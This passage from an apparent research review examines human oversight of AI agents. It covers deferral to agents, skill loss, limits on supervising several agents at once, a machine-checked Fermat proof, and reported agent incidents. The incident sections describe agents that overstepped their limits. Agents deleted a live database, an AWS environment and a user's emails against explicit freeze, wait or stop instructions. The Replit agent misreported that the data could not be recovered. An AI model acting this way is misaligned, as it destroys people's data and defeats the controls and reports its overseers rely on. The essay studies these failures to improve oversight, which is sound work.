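*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (June 2026) uses an earlier project in which many research teams studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The teams' results differed partly because their members had different attitudes to immigration. But when the experimenters gave two coding agents an anti-immigration view in the prompt, the agents' average estimates did not detectably change. If research teams deferred to agents like these, the teams' politics might distort the results less, but readers would also see less of the disagreement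 that shows how much a result depends on the method.

### Following good advice on an open question

Much of the deferral in the trial may have been reasonable. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The agent offered them a defensible option and an honest argument for it. If either option will do, accepting the agent's suggestion is a sensible way to save time for work that can go wrong.

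The analyses done with the agent also seem to have been good. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of them, compared with 55% of those done without AI, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This comparison gives people a reason to listen to the agent, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the coin flips determined which side the agent took, not who had an agent.

The innocent explanation is less convincing for participants who already had a view. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched sides, and the 53-point effect implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is also reasonable, but these participants mostly heard one side's argument, since the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.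 A real cooperative would be paying the analyst partly to judge what suits its members, but in this experiment a coin flip usually decided that.

An agent without instructions to take a side might push less firmly, so the 72 points may not apply to everyday use. The trial also used a single task with invented data.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the agent's. This would reverse the usual order in the trial, where the agent stated its side first on 77% of decisions. But the people who switched had already taken a side, which suggests that having a view isn't enough to keep it. That evidence is weak, because the trial included only about 200 analytical decisions and the agent spoke first on most of them. A written record would at least show that the analyst had changed their mind.

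Turner, who writes about data science, suggests telling the agent, in its standing instruction file, to point out such choices and explain why the analyst might choose differently. This addresses the problem more directly because it gives the analyst the arguments on both sides. The trial tested neither remedy.

### The argument that agents erode oversight

A person can resist an agent's preferences only if they know enough to form their own. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's worry about lost practice to agents, in an argument with four steps:

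1. People who use agents do less of the underlying work and thinking themselves.
2. With less practice, experts lose skills and beginners fail to acquire them.
3. People with less skill and attention are worse at overseeing agents.
4. Builders train agents partly on people's approval, so careless approvals reward agents for work that is easy to approve, which makes oversight worse still.

The evidence that people do less of the work themselves comes directly from research on the use of agents. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, roughly twice as much as a year earlier. According to company records, Claude Code took around 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about ten six months before.

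The loss of practice is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Staff estimated that they would never have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, so that part took no practice away. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. However, they were describing models that Anthropic has since replaced with more capable ones.

### Beginners who don't learn and experts who lose practice

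The best evidence about beginners comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised experiment also from Anthropic. In it, 52 programmers, most of them junior, completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the assisted group averaged 50% while the other group averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

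How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Those who asked it to explain concepts scored much better than those who had it write the code, though participants chose their own approach.

The assistant answered questions in a chat window and did not act on its own. An agent leaves its user with even less to do, so the effect could be larger, but the experiment didn't test this. The experiment also measured only what people learned in one sitting, and someone who needed the library every day might catch up within a month.

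The most striking evidence on experts comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI, some in the three months before it was introduced and some in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

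The study did not randomly assign centres to adopt AI, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients who had a colonoscopy without AI. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have got used to a machine pointing out growths and searched less carefully when it was off. That would be just as bad for patients, but a doctor could probably recover from it faster than from a loss of skill.

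A tool can also make experts perform worse while they are using it. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the software. This result comes from only six people and doesn't show a lasting loss of skill, but it is a reason to doubt that expertise protects people from this effect.

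Neither medical tool was an agent, since both only marked things in an image. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. They describe this as initial evidence, but it is even less comparable to overseeing an agent, because brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone can check an agent's work.

Most of the evidence that people lose skills when they use agents is self-reported. Some Anthropic staff feared they were losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code. One said that when producing output is so easy, it is harder "to actually take the time to learn something".

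### Whether less skilled people oversee agents worse

Research experience and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce deferral in the trial. With 50 participants, the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), another experiment with a data-science agent, found that expertise did matter. Twenty professionals with varying knowledge of data science completed a large US company's hiring assessment with access to the same agent, describing their thoughts as they worked. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less.

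These results are compatible because an expert can spot the flaw in an invalid solution, but there is no flaw to spot when choosing between two valid methods. Expertise may therefore help people catch mistakes without making them less likely to adopt an agent's preferences.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden defects than beginners did, which fits this interpretation. But both experiments compare different people at one time, so they don't show that a person who loses skill gets worse at oversight. The experts may also have been naturally more careful or more confident about disagreeing with an agent.

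Mitchell and colleagues also combine loss of skill with loss of attention. Attention to permission prompts seems to fall within a single session and may recover by the next morning, but someone who has forgotten how to debug will not relearn it overnight. A remedy for one problem may therefore do nothing for the other.

### Training on careless approvals

The last step of the argument is the most speculative. Builders commonly train models on people's ratings of the models' answers and evaluate deployed agents partly by whether users approve of the results. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans over work that invites scrutiny, even if nobody intended it.

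Research on chatbots gives some support for this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, and a study of Claude conversations in which users favourably rated exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. But they offer no case in which worn-out overseers' approvals made an agent harder to oversee, and they call the loop "potential".

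Mitchell and colleagues note that builders are shifting towards feedback from AI models when they train agents. They see this as one more reason not to count on human feedback to correct agents. The shift would also weaken the loop, since agents can't learn from approvals that are never used in training.

### Do skills disappear or change?

One reply is that people's skills are changing and don't need to be preserved in their old form. Many of Anthropic's staff said they could now do work they couldn't do before. One backend engineer built a complex user interface, which surprised the company's designers. Another engineer compared using Claude to relying on Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute.

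Some lost skills, such as remembering a programming language's punctuation, surely don't matter for oversight, because the agent can supply what the programmer forgets. Losing the ability to work out why a program fails is more serious, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging. Being able to work in more areas may also create a problem, because people can now produce work where they are least able to judge it. The engineer who built the interface said, "Claude did this - I just prompted it." A security engineer at the company described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", and said that only someone with experience would have recognised it as a problem.

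Mitchell and colleagues consider a related objection, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference between the tools is real, but it shows only that adapting to agents will be harder. Their other evidence on this point is mostly self-reports and the essay-writing study, so whether people will adapt is still an open question.

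### Fewer and better-placed checks

Another reply is that people could preserve their attention by checking less often. Mitchell and colleagues agree with much of this and describe expert attention as scarce. They suggest letting agents act freely within set limits, using software to verify whatever needs no judgement, and having people review a finished unit of work as a whole instead of approving each step.

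This is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. Having fewer decisions to make did not help the participants in Yan's short experiment.

Checking less often also doesn't improve the overseer's skill and may weaken it, because a person who looks at the agent's work only twice a day gets less practice than one who follows it closely. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, though employers would have to give up some of the time the agent saves. They also recommend that whoever approves an agent's work should not benefit from the approval, which rules out the usual arrangement where the user is also the overseer.

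They suggest measuring how long people spend on reviews and how often reviewers disagree with the agent, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may start trying to score well on these measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad can leave the window open for longer.

### What a longitudinal study would have to measure

A proper test of the erosion argument would need to follow the same people for months or years, ideally from before they started using agents. It would also need to randomly assign some of them to use agents less or to regularly work without them. Otherwise, people who delegate heavily might differ from the rest in ways unrelated to agents.

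The researchers would need to measure unaided skill and oversight separately, because people might forget how to write code but remain good at judging it. To measure skill, they could ask participants to diagnose a broken program without AI every few months. To measure oversight, they could plant known errors in an agent's work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest employers do, and count how many the participants catch.

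Researchers would also have to count how often participants reject sound work. Suppose someone catches 60% of planted errors at the start and wrongly rejects 10% of sound work. A year later they catch only 40%. If they now reject 4% of sound work, their sensitivity (the d′ from research on rare targets) is still about 1.5, so they can tell good work from bad as well as before but have become less willing to object. If they still reject 10%, their sensitivity has fallen to about 1.0, which suggests that they have lost some of that ability. The first case calls for different incentives or a fresher reviewer, while practice might help in the second.

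The planted errors would have to stay equally difficult even as the agents change, or the researchers could not compare scores from different years.

Planted errors can't reveal deferral, so it needs its own test. The researchers could repeat the coin-flip design on practice tasks every few months to see whether the 72-point effect grows as people get used to an agent. Each round would need new tasks and a plausible reason for the agent's opinions, because participants who learned about the coin flips would probably start to argue back.

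Beginners would need a separate comparison, with people who learned without agents. A junior programmer who has always worked with agents has no earlier skill to lose, so their scores could rise every year and still end up well below that group's.

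## Coordinating with several agents and in mixed teams

Most people in these experiments supervised one agent at a time. Many developers now run several, and research on robots offers a way to estimate how many agents one person can supervise.

### The fan-out estimate

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give a formula for the largest number of robots one person can manage, which researchers call fan-out:

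fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working well again.

Suppose an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention. During those 12 minutes the person can attend to four other agents, so the estimate is 12/3 + 1 = 5 agents per person. When the person finishes with the fifth agent, the first one needs attention again.

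Five is an upper limit, because five agents would keep this person busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three agents would take up nine minutes in every 15, or 60%, and four would take up 80%. The formula also assumes that the robots are identical and don't depend on each other, which is often untrue of agents working on the same program.

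Cummings and Mitchell add the time a robot spends waiting (WT), which changes the formula to NT/(IT + WT) + 1. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In their simulation, one person supervised four military drones. Including waiting time lowered the estimates by up to 67%, mainly because of problems that operators hadn't noticed. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators mostly handled exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%.

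Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) divides it into choosing which robot to help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots to choose between and remember. For agents, someone may also have to review the finished work. With some invented but modest figures, the estimate of five drops quickly:

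| What the estimate includes | Calculation | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes of attention | 12/3 + 1 | 5 |
| Also one minute to remember what the agent was doing | 12/4 + 1 | 4 |
| Also two minutes before the person responds | 12/(4 + 2) + 1 | 3 |
| Also six minutes to review the result | 12/(10 + 2) + 1 | 2 |

Six minutes of review may be optimistic. *ParallelPilot* cites an estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person reading every line couldn't keep up with even one agent that wrote without pausing.

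Waiting probably matters less for agents than for drones. A drone that waits too long may miss its target or fail, but a coding agent that has asked a question sits idle. A developer who doesn't mind some idle agents can reasonably run more than the formula allows. Delay is more serious when an agent has misread the request and keeps working, because nothing alerts the developer.

People also differ in how long they are willing to leave a robot alone. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by seeing how long robots could run unattended, but their figures were too high because users stepped in early, sometimes out of distrust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its user thinks it can, and reports better predictions than the two most common models.

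In the example, a nervous user who checks each agent after six minutes can run only three. A user who wrongly believes that agents can work alone for 30 minutes might try to run 11, and each could go wrong for 18 minutes before the user checked it. Users of AI agents are especially likely to misjudge how long agents can work alone, because that time depends on the task and changes with each new model.

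### Why and how developers run several agents

In June 2026, *ParallelPilot* interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Half were PhD interns. On average, they estimated that they did 45% of their coding with parallel sessions, 49% with a single session and 6% without AI. Eight typically ran three sessions at a time. One also described handing small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud.

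Participants mostly ran several agents at once to fill the time they would otherwise have spent waiting for one to finish. But more agents meant more interruptions. One participant, who ran five or six at once, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or trying to redirect it.

The researchers group participants' coping strategies into planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. These address much the same problems that lower the fan-out estimate.

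Participants planned by splitting a project into small tasks and writing down what each agent needed to know. Eleven of the 14 also isolated the tasks so that no two agents changed the same files, which makes the agents more independent, as the formula assumes. Another participant accepted the overlaps and fixed the conflicts later. One person found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

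Half of the participants kept written logs of what each agent had tried and decided. These logs make it faster to get back into a task. One person without a log had forgotten what they had told the first agent by the time they returned to it.

To cut waiting time, ten participants arranged their screens to show every session at a glance. They still had to decide which agent needed them first. They looked for agents that had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken far too long. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but participants missed these signals most often.

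### A tool for supervising several agents

The researchers then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to support these practices. It warns the user when two tasks would change the same file, summarises each session, and shows on one screen which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

In August 2026, 16 of the company's staff tried the tool. They worked on two small programs for up to 20 minutes each, one with the tool and one without it, using GitHub Copilot's agents both times. Each program came with six tickets, which are short written requests for changes. The researchers varied the order and which program went with the tool.

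| Measure (average) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Felt that stepping in redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

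Participants completed tickets 63% faster with the tool. The changes in the last two rows were not statistically significant.

The 63% gain doesn't account for review time, because participants didn't have to review the code or merge the changes. The researchers only lightly checked that each completed ticket matched a real change in the program. The rates in the table work out to roughly 3.7 minutes per ticket without the tool and 2.2 minutes with it. If a developer also spent three minutes reviewing each ticket, the gain would fall to about 27%.

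Other features of the trial could have made the gain look too small. With the tool, 14 of the 16 participants finished all six tickets, so they couldn't show whether they could do more. Six of the eight people who used the tool first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it. But 15 of the 16 participants were fairly new to running parallel agents, and experienced users may already have their own ways of doing what the tool does.

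The control ratings are perhaps the most useful result. People felt much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but not clearly better at correcting it. With 16 participants, the trial was large enough to detect the improvement in noticing but could easily have missed a small one in control.

Participants' comments suggest why the two didn't go together. Switching between sessions to see what each agent was doing had been tedious, but it also kept people familiar with the work. They switched less with the tool, and one participant described this as "giving up my internal representation". A status display can't show whether an agent that reports finishing has written the right program. When the researchers asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it.

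### Teams of people and agents

Agents can also join a team as members. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a move from one person working with one agent to shared workspaces where people set the strategy and Claude does the work. This is a vendor's account of how people should use its product, and there is little experimental evidence on such teams.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) studied teams of two. Their October 2026 revision covers 2,234 people recruited online and randomly paired with either another person or an agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad. Ju and Aral didn't tell participants whether their partner was human, but about 95% of those with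 an agent realised it wasn't.

People paired with an agent sent 56% more messages than people paired with a human. A larger share of their messages was about the task, while human pairs spent more of theirs on things like building rapport. They also made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, so they spent less time writing and more time telling their partner what to write. The agent wrote about 58% of the text, while each partner in a human pair wrote 50% on average.

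People working with an agent also submitted 50% more ads per person than people in human pairs. A human pair still made more in total, eight ads for every six from a person with an agent, so the agent replaced only part of a second worker. Part of the per-person gap may come from the rules, which required both people in a human pair to confirm each ad. Because nobody worked alone, the experiment can't show whether the agent made people faster or whether having to agree with another person slowed them down.

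A separate group of people rated the ads. Teams with an agent got higher ratings for text (by 0.32 points out of seven) and slightly lower ones for images (by 0.14). Their text was also more uniform. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X and found no significant overall difference between ads from teams with and without an agent in clicks, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. Only this part of the experiment took place in the field, since the teams had worked in a paid online session.

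Ju and Aral also conclude that task-focused messages to the agent produced better and more varied ads. The evidence for this is weaker because participants chose how to write to the agent, so those who wrote task-focused messages may just have been better at the job. The same problem affects their finding that people who left more of the writing to the agent got better text but submitted fewer ads.

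The agent ran on GPT-4o in October 2024, so its weakness with images is probably out of date. The change in how people worked seems more likely to last, since developers now also direct agents more than they write code. The experiment doesn't show how well participants checked text they hadn't written, because the researchers planted no errors in it.

### Dozens of agents and one proof

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents translated a later version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had expected this to take years, but Anthropic reports that it took 11 days and 13 million lines of code.

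Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for this kind of work, led the attempt. He chose the goal and occasionally told the agents what to work on first, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents decided how to divide the proof, wrote the intermediate statements and proved them.

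This arrangement is unusual. Under the fan-out formula, a person giving 36 agents three minutes of attention each would need every agent to work alone for 105 minutes. Peng avoided this problem by giving instructions to the project as a whole, and software did most of the work of coordinating and checking the agents.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped coordinating well. Anthropic's team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and others had built. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could prove one statement assuming the statements below it were true, while other agents proved those. The tree shows which statements depend on which, keeps the agents' work separate and records what they have finished. The developers in the *ParallelPilot*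 interviews did all this by hand for about three agents.

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is worth proving. Agents therefore reviewed each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and this caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma (a minor result used to prove a bigger one), and another found a counterexample by working through a case that the first had only argued about. Claude chose most of the excerpts that Anthropic published from the agents' reasoning, so they may not be typical of the run.

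Prove2Me had checked each proof separately, so after the platform marked the theorem as proved, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as one project. The build would have failed if the proof contained a gap or used anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An outside tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement. A second checker, written independently of Lean's own, also accepted the whole proof.

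The second checker was a sensible precaution. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in Lean that let a very short, bogus proof of the same theorem pass as checked. It affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The bug is no reason to doubt the agents' proof, but someone still has to oversee the proof checker.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, called the work an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Both can be true because mathematicians already accepted Wiles's proof.

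The method also seems to work on smaller projects. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise another well-known result, Vinogradov's three primes theorem, in three days.

### Work that no machine can check

Peng could ignore nearly everything the agents wrote because if an agent proved something useless in the middle of the proof, the later proofs that needed it would fail. In the fruit fly analysis, by contrast, the agent's method was wrong but its final number passed the test. Most office work is more like the fly analysis, because a report can contain a bad assumption and still end with a plausible recommendation.

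The goal was also unusually easy to state. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Other formalisation projects take more human work. In a September 2025 discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025), a member of an earlier AI project explains that people checked the critical Lean statements by hand to make sure they meant what the mathematicians intended. Someone who asks an agent for a market analysis or a new feature usually can't write down everything that would make the result correct, so a machine can't fully check it.

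Software falls in between, because tests check a program automatically but can miss mistakes. A team could reasonably assign many agents to the parts of a project whose tests a person has checked, and have a person closely supervise the rest.

Even a perfect check of correctness leaves out things people care about. Two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof. Claude said that it was not readable as mathematics and that about two in five of the theorem statements in its files were word-for-word copies of statements in other files. Moving the proof to a newer version of Lean had required individual repairs to 19% of its files. These problems matter little for a theorem that only needs proving once, but they would be serious in a program that a company had to maintain for ten years.

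When a machine can't check the agents' work, the time a person needs to review it limits how many agents are useful. Suppose an agent takes an hour to write a report and a person needs 30 minutes to check it properly. The fan-out estimate is 60/30 + 1 = 3. If a new model writes the report in half the time, the estimate falls to 30/30 + 1 = 2. In both cases, the person can check only two reports an hour.

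## Reports of incidents

When people give AI agents more work than they can check, some mistakes do damage before anyone notices them. News organisations and companies have described several such failures from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to partly reconstruct what the overseer knew at the time. Most of these accounts come from people with an interest in who is blamed.

### The Replit database

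Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people who start software businesses. In July 2025 he spent nine days building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, a platform for creating and running software. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he wanted a front end for a database of business contacts, which he also kept on Replit.

Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, meaning to stop making changes. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". When he returned to the project, the agent had deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reports that data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies was lost. Lemkin apparently wasn't watching when it happened, so he couldn't stop it.

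The freeze evidently put no technical limits on the agent, and Lemkin had reason to doubt that the agent would obey it. In a post that appears in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he wrote that he had been excited to get back to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He and the agent had greatly improved the app's main pages that day, which may explain why he kept going.

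The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" and that recovery was impossible, but Replit recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also undoes database changes, and that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent when it told him otherwise. He was relying on the agent for information about damage it had caused. The agent's claim that it panicked isn't good evidence of why it acted as it did, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour that has little to do with the real cause.

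*AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Lemkin blamed the product and that Replit's chief executive apologised. The Register's report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), treated the deletion as Lemkin's claim, but the apology suggests that Replit accepted the main facts. Replit also announced that it would separate test databases from live ones.

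### The Amazon outage

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

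Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, not AI. An engineer had used a role (a set of permissions) that allowed more than expected, and the company argued that the same thing could happen with any tool or manual work. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer. It normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to a report from The Verge in the AI Incident Database, *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026).

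AWS also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), a column reposted on longform.social, quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that the engineer "thought that they had narrower privileges than they actually had". AWS would not tell the columnist what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had answered. The columnist suspects that Kiro asked something vague about tidying up the environment. The wording matters because approving an explicit request to delete the environment would have been a serious mistake, but an engineer who approved a vague request may not have known that deletion was possible. It is also unclear when the engineer noticed the deletion and whether they could have stopped it.

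The two accounts conflict less than the public argument suggests. The role explains how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted it by hand, though someone who believed they had narrow access would have been less likely to try. "User error" also implies that the engineer was responsible for the role, but Amazon's post did not say who had set it up. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests it wanted more protection than a corrected role would provide.

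### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked the personal agent OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). She had come to trust the agent because it had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

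The agent began deleting messages from Yue's main inbox without asking. She told it to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent to end the program. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, and it is unclear whether she got them back.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue's explanation is that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction. When a session gets too long for the model, software compacts it by replacing earlier messages with a shorter version. Her main inbox was larger than the test one, which presumably made compaction more likely. Weeks of testing could show that the agent understood the instruction, but not that it would still have it after compaction.

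PC Gamer blamed the deletion on a "rookie error". This seems harsh on someone who tested the agent first, told it to wait and noticed the problem immediately. But she had asked only for suggestions, so the agent didn't need permission to delete anything. If she had been able to give it read-only access, it couldn't have deleted anything even after losing the instruction to wait.

Yue could see what the agent was doing but couldn't control it from where she was. Even users who can stop an agent may do so too late. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost about 4,700 files.

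### The television series that an agent probably didn't delete

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality series *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company had given an agent access to the server (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it didn't know of any AI involvement.

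*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the season again, and it will not air until 2027.

TV4 wasn't neutral, since it was investigating a show it had commissioned. But it had less to gain from blaming a person than Amazon did, which sells the agent. As long as there is no better evidence than unnamed sources, TV4's version is the more credible one.

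The original story still spread. On the day it appeared, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the AI claims as disputed. A day later, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* blamed an agent in the headline and reported TV4's finding further down. A list of agent failures compiled from headlines would probably have included this incident.

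### Three near misses at Anthropic

In its August 2026 announcement about auto mode, Anthropic described three harmful actions that its automated approval check had stopped inside the company:

| What the agent was doing | What it tried to do |
|---|---|
| Uploading a report to an internal drive, which failed | Publish the report on a public code-sharing site |
| Working through a long session | Shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of GPUs, the chips that train AI models |
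| Setting up read-only access to billing data | Assign a role with full administrative control of the account |

Anthropic reports that in each case the agent either found a safer way to proceed or checked with the user.

These cases are useful because public reports rarely include failures that did no damage. The billing example also complicates Amazon's defence. If an agent had created that role and an engineer had later used it without realising how broad its permissions were, the company could have called any resulting outage user error.

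But Anthropic chose the examples to support a change to its own product, and it didn't present them alongside cases the check had missed, like those in its engineers' earlier test. The examples also can't show whether a person would have refused the same actions.

### A limit that existed only on paper

The Replit, Amazon and OpenClaw incidents have something in common:

| Incident | What the person relied on | What the agent could still do |
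|---|---|---|
| Replit | An instruction to freeze the code | Delete the live database |
| Amazon | A role that the engineer thought was narrow | Delete a live environment |
| OpenClaw | An instruction to wait for approval | Delete email |

In each case the person believed there was a limit, but the software did not enforce it. A real restriction on access would have prevented the deletion. But three cases don't show how risky it is to rely on an instruction, because many people probably do so every day and lose nothing.

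Complacency may well have played a part, since Lemkin and Yue had both had good results before things went wrong. But people rarely give an agent access to something valuable unless it has already worked well for them, so almost anyone who suffers a serious loss will have had good results first. To test whether complacency contributed, a researcher would need to compare them with people who had the same early success and stayed careful.

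Recovery depended mostly on whether a usable copy existed. Replit could restore Lemkin's database, while TV4 had only raw footage. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that another agent mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups saved only part of the data. A backup is worth having whoever is at fault, provided the agent can't delete it too and somebody has checked that it works.

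### How failures become public

Incident reports don't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many sessions went well for each reported failure. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker involved. That would be about one session in 5,000 if the cases came from a million sessions, or about one in five million if they came from a billion. Neither figure includes unreported cases. Session records are a better guide to frequency, and Tang and colleagues found that damage that was hard to reverse was rare in the developer sessions they studied.

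How much publicity a failure gets depends on who it affects as well as how bad it is. Yue's post had close to ten million views by early March, surely in part because her job is to make AI behave as intended. Someone less well known could lose the same emails without any news coverage. Deletions are also easy to notice and describe in a headline. A wrong method that produces a plausible number, like the one in the fruit fly laboratory, may do more harm without ever being reported as an incident.

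Early mistakes in incident reports can persist. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the Replit deletion as an example of an irreversible error, although Replit recovered the data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a company's data in nine seconds, but it presents the coding tool Cursor as an Anthropic product. Cursor is a separate company, so a reader could easily blame the wrong one.

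Companies also word their statements carefully. Amazon called the Financial Times' claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so the denial was narrower than it sounded. The newspaper's sources may have had their own motives, and may have seen only part of what happened. The Amazon case is hard to use as evidence for the more general worry that people are blamed for systems they don't control, because the engineer's exchange with Kiro remains private.

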